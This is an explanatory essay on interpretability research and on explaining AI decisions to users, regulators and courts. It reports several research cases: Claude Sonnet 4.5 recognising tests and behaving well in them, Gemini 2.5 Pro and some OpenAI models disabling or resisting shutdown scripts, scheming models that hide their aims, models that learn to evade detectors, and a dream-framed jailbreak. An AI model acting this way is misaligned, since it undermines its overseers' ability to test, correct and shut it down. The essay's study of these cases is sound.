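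I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the research but amounts to a concession about the word "understanding". ARC's measures grade explanations, and an explanation can be good even if nobody understands it. The explanation of the ten-weight network is both good and understandable, since a patient reader can follow every step to the error rate. In the larger cases, readers have a fairly clear partial account of the 432-weight network but can't get an estimate from it, while the method for random networks gives excellent estimates but no account of any particular network. Whether researchers should want the account or the estimate is a separate dispute.

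Giving up on explanations that people can read also creates a practical problem, because somebody has to decide whether to trust the estimate. Wu and colleagues could check theirs by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that way, and ARC most wants estimates of very rare events. ARC also doesn't require the estimating algorithm to be able to verify the explanation it receives, and relies instead on a guarantee that estimates will be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. A developer who has trained one network would have to trust that hers is not an exception, and if it were, she couldn't find the mistake by reading the explanation.

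## Should research aim at full understanding or at useful prediction?

ARC gave up on human-readable explanations but still aimed for complete ones. In December 2025, researchers elsewhere publicly disagreed about whether complete explanations were worth pursuing. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. On 1 December, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the sparse language models with small circuits, defended that aim. On 18 December, Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce proposed training AI systems to do the work instead.

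### Judging research by tasks

Nanda had already partly changed his mind by then. Wiblin, who interviewed him earlier in 2025, reported that he thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to find features, still fail to reproduce part of a model's activations, and the error shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the result doesn't show what that part normally does. The behaviour that worries people most now involves long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, which existing methods handle badly.

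The team now starts from a safety problem it expects in future models and looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the problem. It tries the simplest methods first and uses complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate in the usual tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. One prompt might tell the model that it is in a test, and the other that it is talking to a real user. Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 2 on the first prompt, and 1 and 2 on the second. The steering vector is then 4 and 0. Subtracting it during a later test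 lowers the first unit by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. When steered with a vector made from a single pair of prompts, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had spent far more effort on them.

Subtracting the vector repaired a test that had stopped working, without anyone needing to find a circuit. But the 8 per cent figure depends on what the vector contains. If the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and doesn't think it happened here, but ruling it out requires some knowledge of what the vector represents.

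The team's other main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It spent months trying to reduce the reconstruction error without learning what a smaller error would be good for, and it learned more once it set the autoencoders a task. The team had expected a classifier built on interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and linear probes did better than the classifiers built on autoencoder features. A linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

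Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions that might favour sparse autoencoders, such as very few examples, imbalanced data or wrong labels. According to the summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

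Sparse autoencoders can still be useful despite these results, because a linear probe requires someone who already knows what to look for and can label examples of it. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that autoencoders are good for generating explanations nobody had thought of, and do worse than simpler methods only when the concept is known. For example, researchers used them to find a set of features active when a model has learned facts about a person or place. Changing these features could make the model give a made-up answer or reply "I don't know."

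Sometimes the team could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

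Changing the prompt provided the strongest part of this evidence because it tested the explanation by intervention. Written reasoning alone would have been weaker evidence, since a model's description of its own method can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added numbers was. The finding may not extend to other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

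### Gao's case for the full aim

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

Gao's first reason is that behaviour often fits more than one explanation. A model that behaves well in every test may have good aims, or it may be scheming, which means hiding its real aims until it can act on them. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess at the rest, or she can stop it in a debugger, inspect everything, and often discover that several of her assumptions were wrong.

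The second reason is that future systems may be very different from present ones. Without knowing why a safety method works, researchers can't tell when it will stop working. If they understand why, they have a better chance of noticing which changes would break it.

Gao argues that researchers who aim for full understanding can still get feedback on their progress. They can write a description of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the description predicts, and measure how much worse the model gets. They can also disable everything outside a circuit and check whether the circuit still does its task. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

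He measures progress against a 2022 circuit for completing sentences like the one in which Ben decides to give a book to Anna. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the other half of each layer. For behaviour of similar complexity, the sparse models need about half a dozen channels and units. The test was also harder, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text. The earlier work averaged over examples of the task, which can preserve information about the task.

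As Gao says, the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before the approach can explain the most powerful models. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018. He hopes it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, but accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

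One reader replied that full understanding is probably out of reach, at least for a person. Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, the reader argued, and taking one question at a time helps less than it seems to, because being sure of a single answer requires showing that nothing else in the model overturns it. The reader asked how research that settles for good but incomplete arguments differs from the pragmatic kind.

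### Training a model to predict another

Steinhardt writes in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) that the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how networks build complicated things out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and perhaps impossible. He would instead use a great deal of data to train an AI assistant on a task it couldn't do well without learning something about a network's internal structure, and would design the assistant so that people can extract what it has learned.

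Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, built such an assistant for Llama 3.1 8B. It has two parts. The encoder reads Llama's activations from one layer and scores each of 32,768 concepts, which are directions in the space of possible activations:

score of a concept = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) + b

The a's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers learned in training. The encoder keeps the 16 highest scores for each piece of text and sets the rest to zero. The second part, the decoder, is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights. It takes the remaining concepts and a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. Because the decoder has no access to the original activations and the encoder doesn't receive the question, the encoder has to select concepts that would help with many different questions.

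Most of the training needs no labelled answers. The researchers split each web passage into three segments of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder summarises its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. After 72 million tokens, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They held out questions about gender and age as a test. The decoder did about as well on them as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the activations directly.

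A separate program wrote a description of each concept, so a person can inspect the list behind an answer. The lists are readable but rough. When one user asked about hormonal imbalances and Llama's instructions implied that the user was male, two of the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

The decoder could sometimes report things that Llama did not. The researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a clever calculation, while the decoder, working from Llama's activations, often reported the secret hint. Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. One disguised the request as a lesson in a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request half the time,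 and every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time.

However, the decoder sometimes did better without the 16-concept limit that lets people inspect it. It did best on the secret hints when it had all the activations, and removing the limit more than tripled its success on the most complicated jailbreak. The concepts also improved little beyond about 100 million pieces of text, so more data alone may not close the gap between the two versions.

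### Does the assistant explain anything?

Huang, Choi and colleagues write that an assistant which succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the model, so that "its competence implies understanding". Even if they are right, the understanding is in the assistant, whose decoder is as large as Llama and just as hard to interpret. A person who asks it questions is much like a scientist with an oracle, but can also look at the concepts.

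The concepts help, but they are closer to a list of parts than to a mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the field's explanations to be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable. A list of active concepts doesn't show how, or even whether, those concepts produce an answer.

In a study by Huang, Choi and colleagues, Llama usually mentioned the user's safety when it refused harmful requests. The decoder, when asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, and such a broad concept could be active on many prompts that Llama answers willingly. The researchers accept that it is hard to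 test why Llama refused a request.

The other case was Llama's tendency to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates about 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90 per cent of the time. In the calendar, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier work had found that suppressing units related to dates corrects the error, and that intervention gives good reason to think that dates are part of the cause. The assistant supplied a useful hypothesis to test, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders also do well.

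Steinhardt's proposal could go further than this first attempt. He suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions, or to find the units that turn a behaviour on and off. An assistant that had only learned which things tend to occur together would do badly at these tasks. He also suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test.

### Studying networks from the top down

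Some critics had already rejected the aim of full understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and psychologists don't add up the effects of every neuron. A model's weights may fill a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out the unusual cases, where a system is most likely to be dangerous.

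They support this with several disappointing results. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that its results barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the units that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, and these units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

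Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many units that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks has worked on this method himself. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is this kind of tool, so the best example on the pragmatic side also supports his recommendation.

Their argument about unusual cases is also a problem for their own proposal, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit and leaves out even more. The comparison with the weather also doesn't show that the right high-level description of a model exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to check that each of their coarse descriptions worked, and for a few automata they found none that did.

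Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, answers a range of such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. This is only partly convincing, because complete access to a network has not made it understandable so far. His better argument is that studying the insides of models has already improved them. For example, research on how models keep track of word order helped them handle much longer texts.

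Potts concedes that in August 2025 he couldn't point to a clear success for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, as far as the public knows without analysing its circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. But he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 soon broke down in something like this way, and a simple tool and a partial understanding of the model's internals helped.

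### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how soon research should produce results. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five. Gao gives no date. ARC still can't account for a network of 432 weights by its stricter standard. One of Gao's supporters thought a research plan should count as promising if it could produce results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years can agree with that and still choose the steering vector.

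They also differ over what a good score shows. Nanda's team would judge even complete reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, but it warns that a task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do perfectly on some tests and miss any careful liar. A later forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects more generally to judging the field's tools by whether a chosen score improves. The two sides disagree less if the task itself tests understanding. Nanda's team suggests, for example, predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, or finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into it. Gao could accept those tests, but he would add that passing them doesn't show that nothing else is hidden.

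Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, thought that planning research around its expected impact leads people away from the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could hardly have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Ngo wanted methods that researchers could be sure of before relying on them, and regarded the alternative as hoping to get lucky. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to continue with it.

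The strongest case for looking inside models is that some can recognise tests. If a well-meaning model and a scheming one would both pass every test, more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. Studying behaviour may therefore not be enough, but that doesn't mean researchers need to understand everything, since partial knowledge of Sonnet 4.5 was enough to reveal a problem. Partial methods can fail, however, if developers train a model until a detector stops responding, because the model may just have learned to hide what the detector looks for. The supporter of Gao's who was thinking ten years ahead also argued that full understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause. That is plausible, but nobody has yet understood a capable model well enough to find out.

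### What 2026 has added

The main positions seem to have changed little in 2026, but there is more evidence about assistants like the one Steinhardt proposed. Much of it concerns activation oracles. These also answer questions about another model's activations, but they don't have to go through a short list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that this approach gives up mechanistic understanding for convenience, and that the answers are not always reliable.

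An oracle's answer also comes with no measure of how reliable it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating this. They asked four oracles to identify secret words that models had learned but never wrote in their output. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This gave the most right answers with every oracle and best separated right answers from wrong ones. But listing the possible answers requires knowing roughly what to look for, so an investigator may be unable to do it when checking whether a model has a hidden aim that nobody has thought of.

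Oracles can also mislead by omitting concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a method that needs no questions with known answers. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions still contain false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. This is not so surprising, because training rewards the match and not the truth of each sentence. Researchers could catch these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text, but they have nothing so simple to check a claim about a model's aims against.

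## What should an explanation give to someone who did not build the system?

Unlike a researcher who doubts an activation oracle's answer, a borrower, a patient or a shopkeeper usually can't look for other evidence inside the model. An explanation is useful to them mainly for what it helps them do, which might be to predict what the system will do next, notice when it is wrong, contest a decision it has made about them, or repair it. An explanation may give them only some of these abilities. For example, a borrower who learns that the bank used her old address can contest its decision without being able to predict its decisions about other people.

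Different audiences also want explanations to help them do different things. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) mentions regulators who check that a system complies with the law, developers who look for faults, and companies that want their customers' trust. Trust is an odd item on this list because a bad explanation can also increase it.

### Feeling that one understands

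In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a good reason not to judge an explanation by asking the listener whether she understood it, although that is the easiest way. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

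People rated their understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect.

This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If participants were thinking of this kind of knowledge when they first rated themselves, some of the drop came from interpreting the question differently later. Their first ratings were still a poor guide to whether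 they could explain the mechanism.

Language models may encourage this confusion, because anyone who can write a sentence can use them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. The worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect is harder to judge.

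An explanation with gaps can still be good. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's knowledge of mechanisms as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. According to *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026), even scientific explanations are always incomplete, since a complete one would require knowing every relevant variable and condition. A driver can know that worn brake pads are dangerous without knowing how brake fluid transmits pressure. Gaps do harm when the listener needs the missing information and doesn't realise it.

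Heck recommends preregistration, in which scientists write down their predictions and plans before collecting data. Someone who has just heard an explanation of a system could do the same on a small scale by writing down what she expects in five new cases and then trying them.

### Too little to say and too much

An experienced user of a language model may be unable to explain it to a beginner because, like the managers of the sugar factory, she remembers many cases but has no rule to pass on. She can tell a colleague that the model is fine with contracts but unreliable with dates. This advice is useful, but he doesn't know the hundreds of cases behind it, so he can't tell whether it still applies when the model changes or he gets an unusual contract.

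She could pass on more of her skill by showing him real questions, having him guess the model's answers, and then showing him what it answered. This gives him the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition requires. This training is slow, though, and some of what he learns will be out of date when the next model arrives.

Anyone can make a perfect copy of a model's weights, which describe its mechanism completely, but nobody can use that description by reading it. Even a simplified account may be too long, since following the circuits for one short prompt can take an expert hours. Someone with three minutes to decide whether to accept a model's answer can't use such an account, even if every step is correct.

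So an explanation for outsiders has to leave out nearly everything. An experiment on apartment prices suggests that even a very simple system wouldn't entirely avoid this difficulty.

### A formula in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The models gave practically the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and in whether participants could see how the model combined those features or only the result.

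The researchers measured how well people could guess the model's prediction before they saw it, how far their own final estimates departed from that prediction, and whether they noticed when the model made a serious mistake, as it did with some apartments with odd layouts.

People who saw the workings of a model with few features were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely, and seeing the model's workings didn't help people catch its serious errors. If anything, it made them worse at this, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

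An invented formula shows how someone can know exactly what a model will do and still miss its mistake:

price = $300,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $200,000

Under a pricing model's formula, a 600-square-foot apartment costs $700,000 with one bathroom and $1.3 million with three. Anyone who has the formula can work this out, but seeing that the second price is absurd requires realizing that two more bathrooms would leave little room to sleep. Checking the arithmetic keeps attention on the formula, when the relevant knowledge is about apartments. A warning that the model was trained on few small apartments with three bathrooms might help more than the formula does.

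The result comes from a model with a few numbers, so it may not apply to systems whose workings nobody can display this way. But it is evidence against the common assumption that people who can see how a system works will supervise it well.

### Can models explain themselves?

A language model can explain its own behavior in a short, plain answer addressed to the person who asked. These explanations can be false. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it probably had not used. But they might still help people predict what the model will do.

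Researchers test this with counterfactual simulatability, which measures how accurately someone who has read a model's explanation can infer its answers to related questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user would expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled her, even though the first answer was correct. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2023, found that how plausible an explanation seemed did not indicate how well people could use it to predict the model's answers.

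*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study used short yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered them and gave two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning and justifications of answers they had already given. The researchers then changed the questions in seven ways, for instance turning "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

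Two other language models, one weaker and one stronger, had to predict the answers to the new questions, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. These figures probably overstate how informative the explanations were. On one kind of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The judges seem to have been free not to guess, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often when they had an explanation.

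Hong and Roth also showed people 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups, and explanations from GPT-4. They told participants to predict what the "robot" would answer, whether or not they agreed with it, and to say how confident they were and why. People also predicted more accurately with explanations than without.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the judges no more than justifications written afterwards, so the explanations may have helped by showing which facts the model gives when asked, such as the top speed of a cheetah. The same facts are likely to affect its answer about sports cars. A justification written afterwards can show these facts even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

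Open-ended tasks are harder because no explanation lets anyone predict a summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* therefore counts an explanation as useful if it narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony. By this standard, models' explanations helped with news summaries but were much less useful for medical suggestions.

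The least encouraging result concerns unusual behaviour and mistakes, which are probably what people most want explained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from a small and a large Qwen model. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript of what the Qwen model had done and predicted how it would respond if details of the prompt changed. Their predictions were no better when they also read the Qwen model's own explanation.

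The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the model's behaviour, many of them wrong. Believing these claims apparently did little harm to weak judges, whose own guesses were poor anyway, but led strong judges to abandon better guesses.

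These judges were all models, so people might not react the same way. If they did, a beginner would gain a little from a confident explanation, but someone who knew the model well would do better to trust her experience. These results may differ from Hong and Roth's because the questions were different. The model's general knowledge helps a reader predict an answer about cheetahs, but it helps much less in predicting when the model will do something strange.

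### What a refused customer must be told

European law already requires explanations of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide what counts as an explanation. An Austrian operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

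When she asked for the reasons, the company sent her a score and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. This information indicated that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal more puzzling. An Austrian court found in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and she sued again.

The court hearing her new case asked an expert what the company should provide. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

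The Court of Justice reasoned instead from the explanation's purpose. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can give her view of it and contest it. She can't do either properly unless she understands the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

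Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court's position is close to the view that a list of parts isn't an explanation, but the Court based it on what the customer had to be able to do.

It also suggested telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result. Suppose the company requires 60 points and CK has 57, and two more years at her present address would have given her another 4. She can check whether the company has the right date for her last move, and she can argue that someone who moved recently is no less likely to pay a phone bill. She still doesn't know how the rule treats other people, so she would find it hard to show that it discriminates.

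A company could produce an explanation like this for a neural network by running it again with one item of data changed. It would not have to trace a circuit, so the requirement is practical even for systems that nobody fully understands. But the words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible account. If a language model had assessed CK and then generated an explanation of the assessment, the company would need some evidence that the explanation was true. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the favourable result it had sent CK and the one that led to the refusal.

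Companies often respond to such requests by saying that their methods are secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, explains that a company that objects this way must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore read the formula while the customer gets a shorter account. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

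### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems. A person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

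The systems concerned include those that evaluate people's credit, filter job applications or assess students. The right is broader than the GDPR's in one way, because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at a computer's score, the customer may still be able to ask what part the score played.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that the article will have limited practical effect. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court relied on the same purpose in CK's case.

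The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some provisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy with the changes marked, shows that Article 86 was not postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were not postponed still began to apply on 2 August.

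However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. So the right to an explanation is formally in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers are not. It is unclear from the wording whether anyone can use the right before then.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present credit model unchanged may therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. For now, someone in CK's position has a much stronger claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

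### A wrong sum explained to three people

In this invented example, a shopkeeper asks a language model to add two prices, 47 and 38, and it answers 75 instead of 85. Suppose that, like Haiku, the model estimates the size of the total on one path and works out the last digit on another. The last digit, 5, is correct, but the estimate is about 76 instead of about 86. The model answers 75 because that is the nearest number to 76 that ends in 5.

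The shopkeeper needs an account she can remember. If she learns that the model works out the last digit separately from the rough size of the total, and sometimes gets the size wrong, she can see why checking the last digit won't catch this error. 7 plus 8 ends in 5, and so does the model's answer. Rounding the prices to 50 and 40 works better, because the total should be a little under 90 and 75 is too low. She still can't predict which sums will go wrong or repair the model, so she might reasonably decide to use a calculator.

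An engineer needs to know where the error arises. Her explanation is a graph of the features that were active during this sum, including one for "the total is about 76". She tests it by suppressing that feature and activating the one for "about 86". If the answer changes to 85, she has good evidence that she has found the faulty step. She can train the model more on sums of this kind, or have the program send all sums to a calculator, and then test whether the change worked. But the graph covers only one sum, so it doesn't show how many customers have received wrong totals.

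A regulator cares most about that number. Suppose the company runs the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and finds 120 errors, a rate of 1.2 per cent. If shops use the model for 50,000 sums a day, and their sums are like the ones in the test, about 600 totals a day will be wrong. The regulator can compare the error rate with those of other products, require a calculator, and check the rate again afterwards. He doesn't need the graph for any of this. But the rate may be quite different for three-digit prices or foreign currencies, and without some account of the mechanism he has little basis for guessing whether it would be higher or lower.

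| Listener | Account | What the listener can then do | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | The last digit and the rough size come from separate steps, and the size can be wrong | Choose a check that catches the error, dispute a bill | Which sums fail, and how to repair the model |
| Engineer | The features active during this sum, with a test of the faulty one | Change the model or bypass it, and test the repair | How often it fails, and whom that affects |
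| Regulator | The error rate on a stated set of sums, and how the product uses them | Compare products, order a correction, check that it worked | Why it fails, and what happens with other kinds of sum |

If the shopkeeper asked the model how it got the total, it might generate the explanation that it had added 7 and 8, carried the 1 and added the tens. That explanation is easier to follow than any of the three accounts, but it would give her no reason to suspect the size of the total, since a person who carried the 1 correctly would have got 85. It would also lead the engineer to look for the fault in a carrying step that may not exist.

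The other three accounts are compatible, and each is true but incomplete. Problems arise when someone gives one of them to a listener who needs a different one. For example, if a regulator asks about error rates and a company responds with a graph of features, the response is accurate but avoids the question.

### Short descriptions of language models

Most people will never hear an account even as detailed as the shopkeeper's. They will hear that a language model is a text predictor, a blurry copy of the web, or a character a computer is playing. One way to compare these descriptions as explanations is to ask what someone who believed each one would predict.

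"Text predictor" is the most accurate label for how the models are trained, although Atakishiyev and colleagues recount that developers later adapted them for conversation, partly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who remembers the phrase will expect fluent sentences whether or not they are true, and won't be surprised by an invented reference in perfect academic style. She might even guess that a model asked how it adds would give the textbook method, because people write about addition that way.

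But many people take the phrase to mean that a model can only repeat what it has read. They would expect it to fail at any sum that wasn't in its training data, yet Haiku's method is not limited to sums it has memorised. Without that mistaken assumption, the phrase is true but rules out very little, because any answer the model could give is a series of predicted words.

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed picture that keeps the general impression but loses detail. The comparison helps predict how ChatGPT handles facts: well-known ones usually survive, while obscure ones come out plausible but wrong, in the same style. It is less useful for predicting skills, because a blurred copy of many worked sums would not contain a general method for doing new ones.

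In the same year, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. This helps with manner and conduct. A person who accepts it will expect the tone to stay steady unless the instructions describe a different character. The description also fits emergent misalignment, as though the model had learned from the insecure code to play a villain. But that result surprised experts, so the description may only seem to have predicted it.

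Ideas about character help much less in predicting what a model can do. A model in the role of a patient mathematics teacher may still answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Describing a model as playing a role can also suggest that an actor with its own aims is behind the role, which is a much larger claim and needs separate evidence.

Many users probably treat the model as a knowledgeable person, with no description of it in mind. This works for phrasing requests, but it misleads people about what the model can do, as Vafa and colleagues found.

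| Description | A prediction it gets right | A prediction it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | False answers can be as fluent as true ones | It can't do a sum it has never read (if "predictor" means "repeater") |
| Blurry copy of the web | Obscure facts are less reliable than famous ones | It has no general methods, only traces of examples |
| Played character | Its manner changes with the role it is given | It has the skills that such a character would have |
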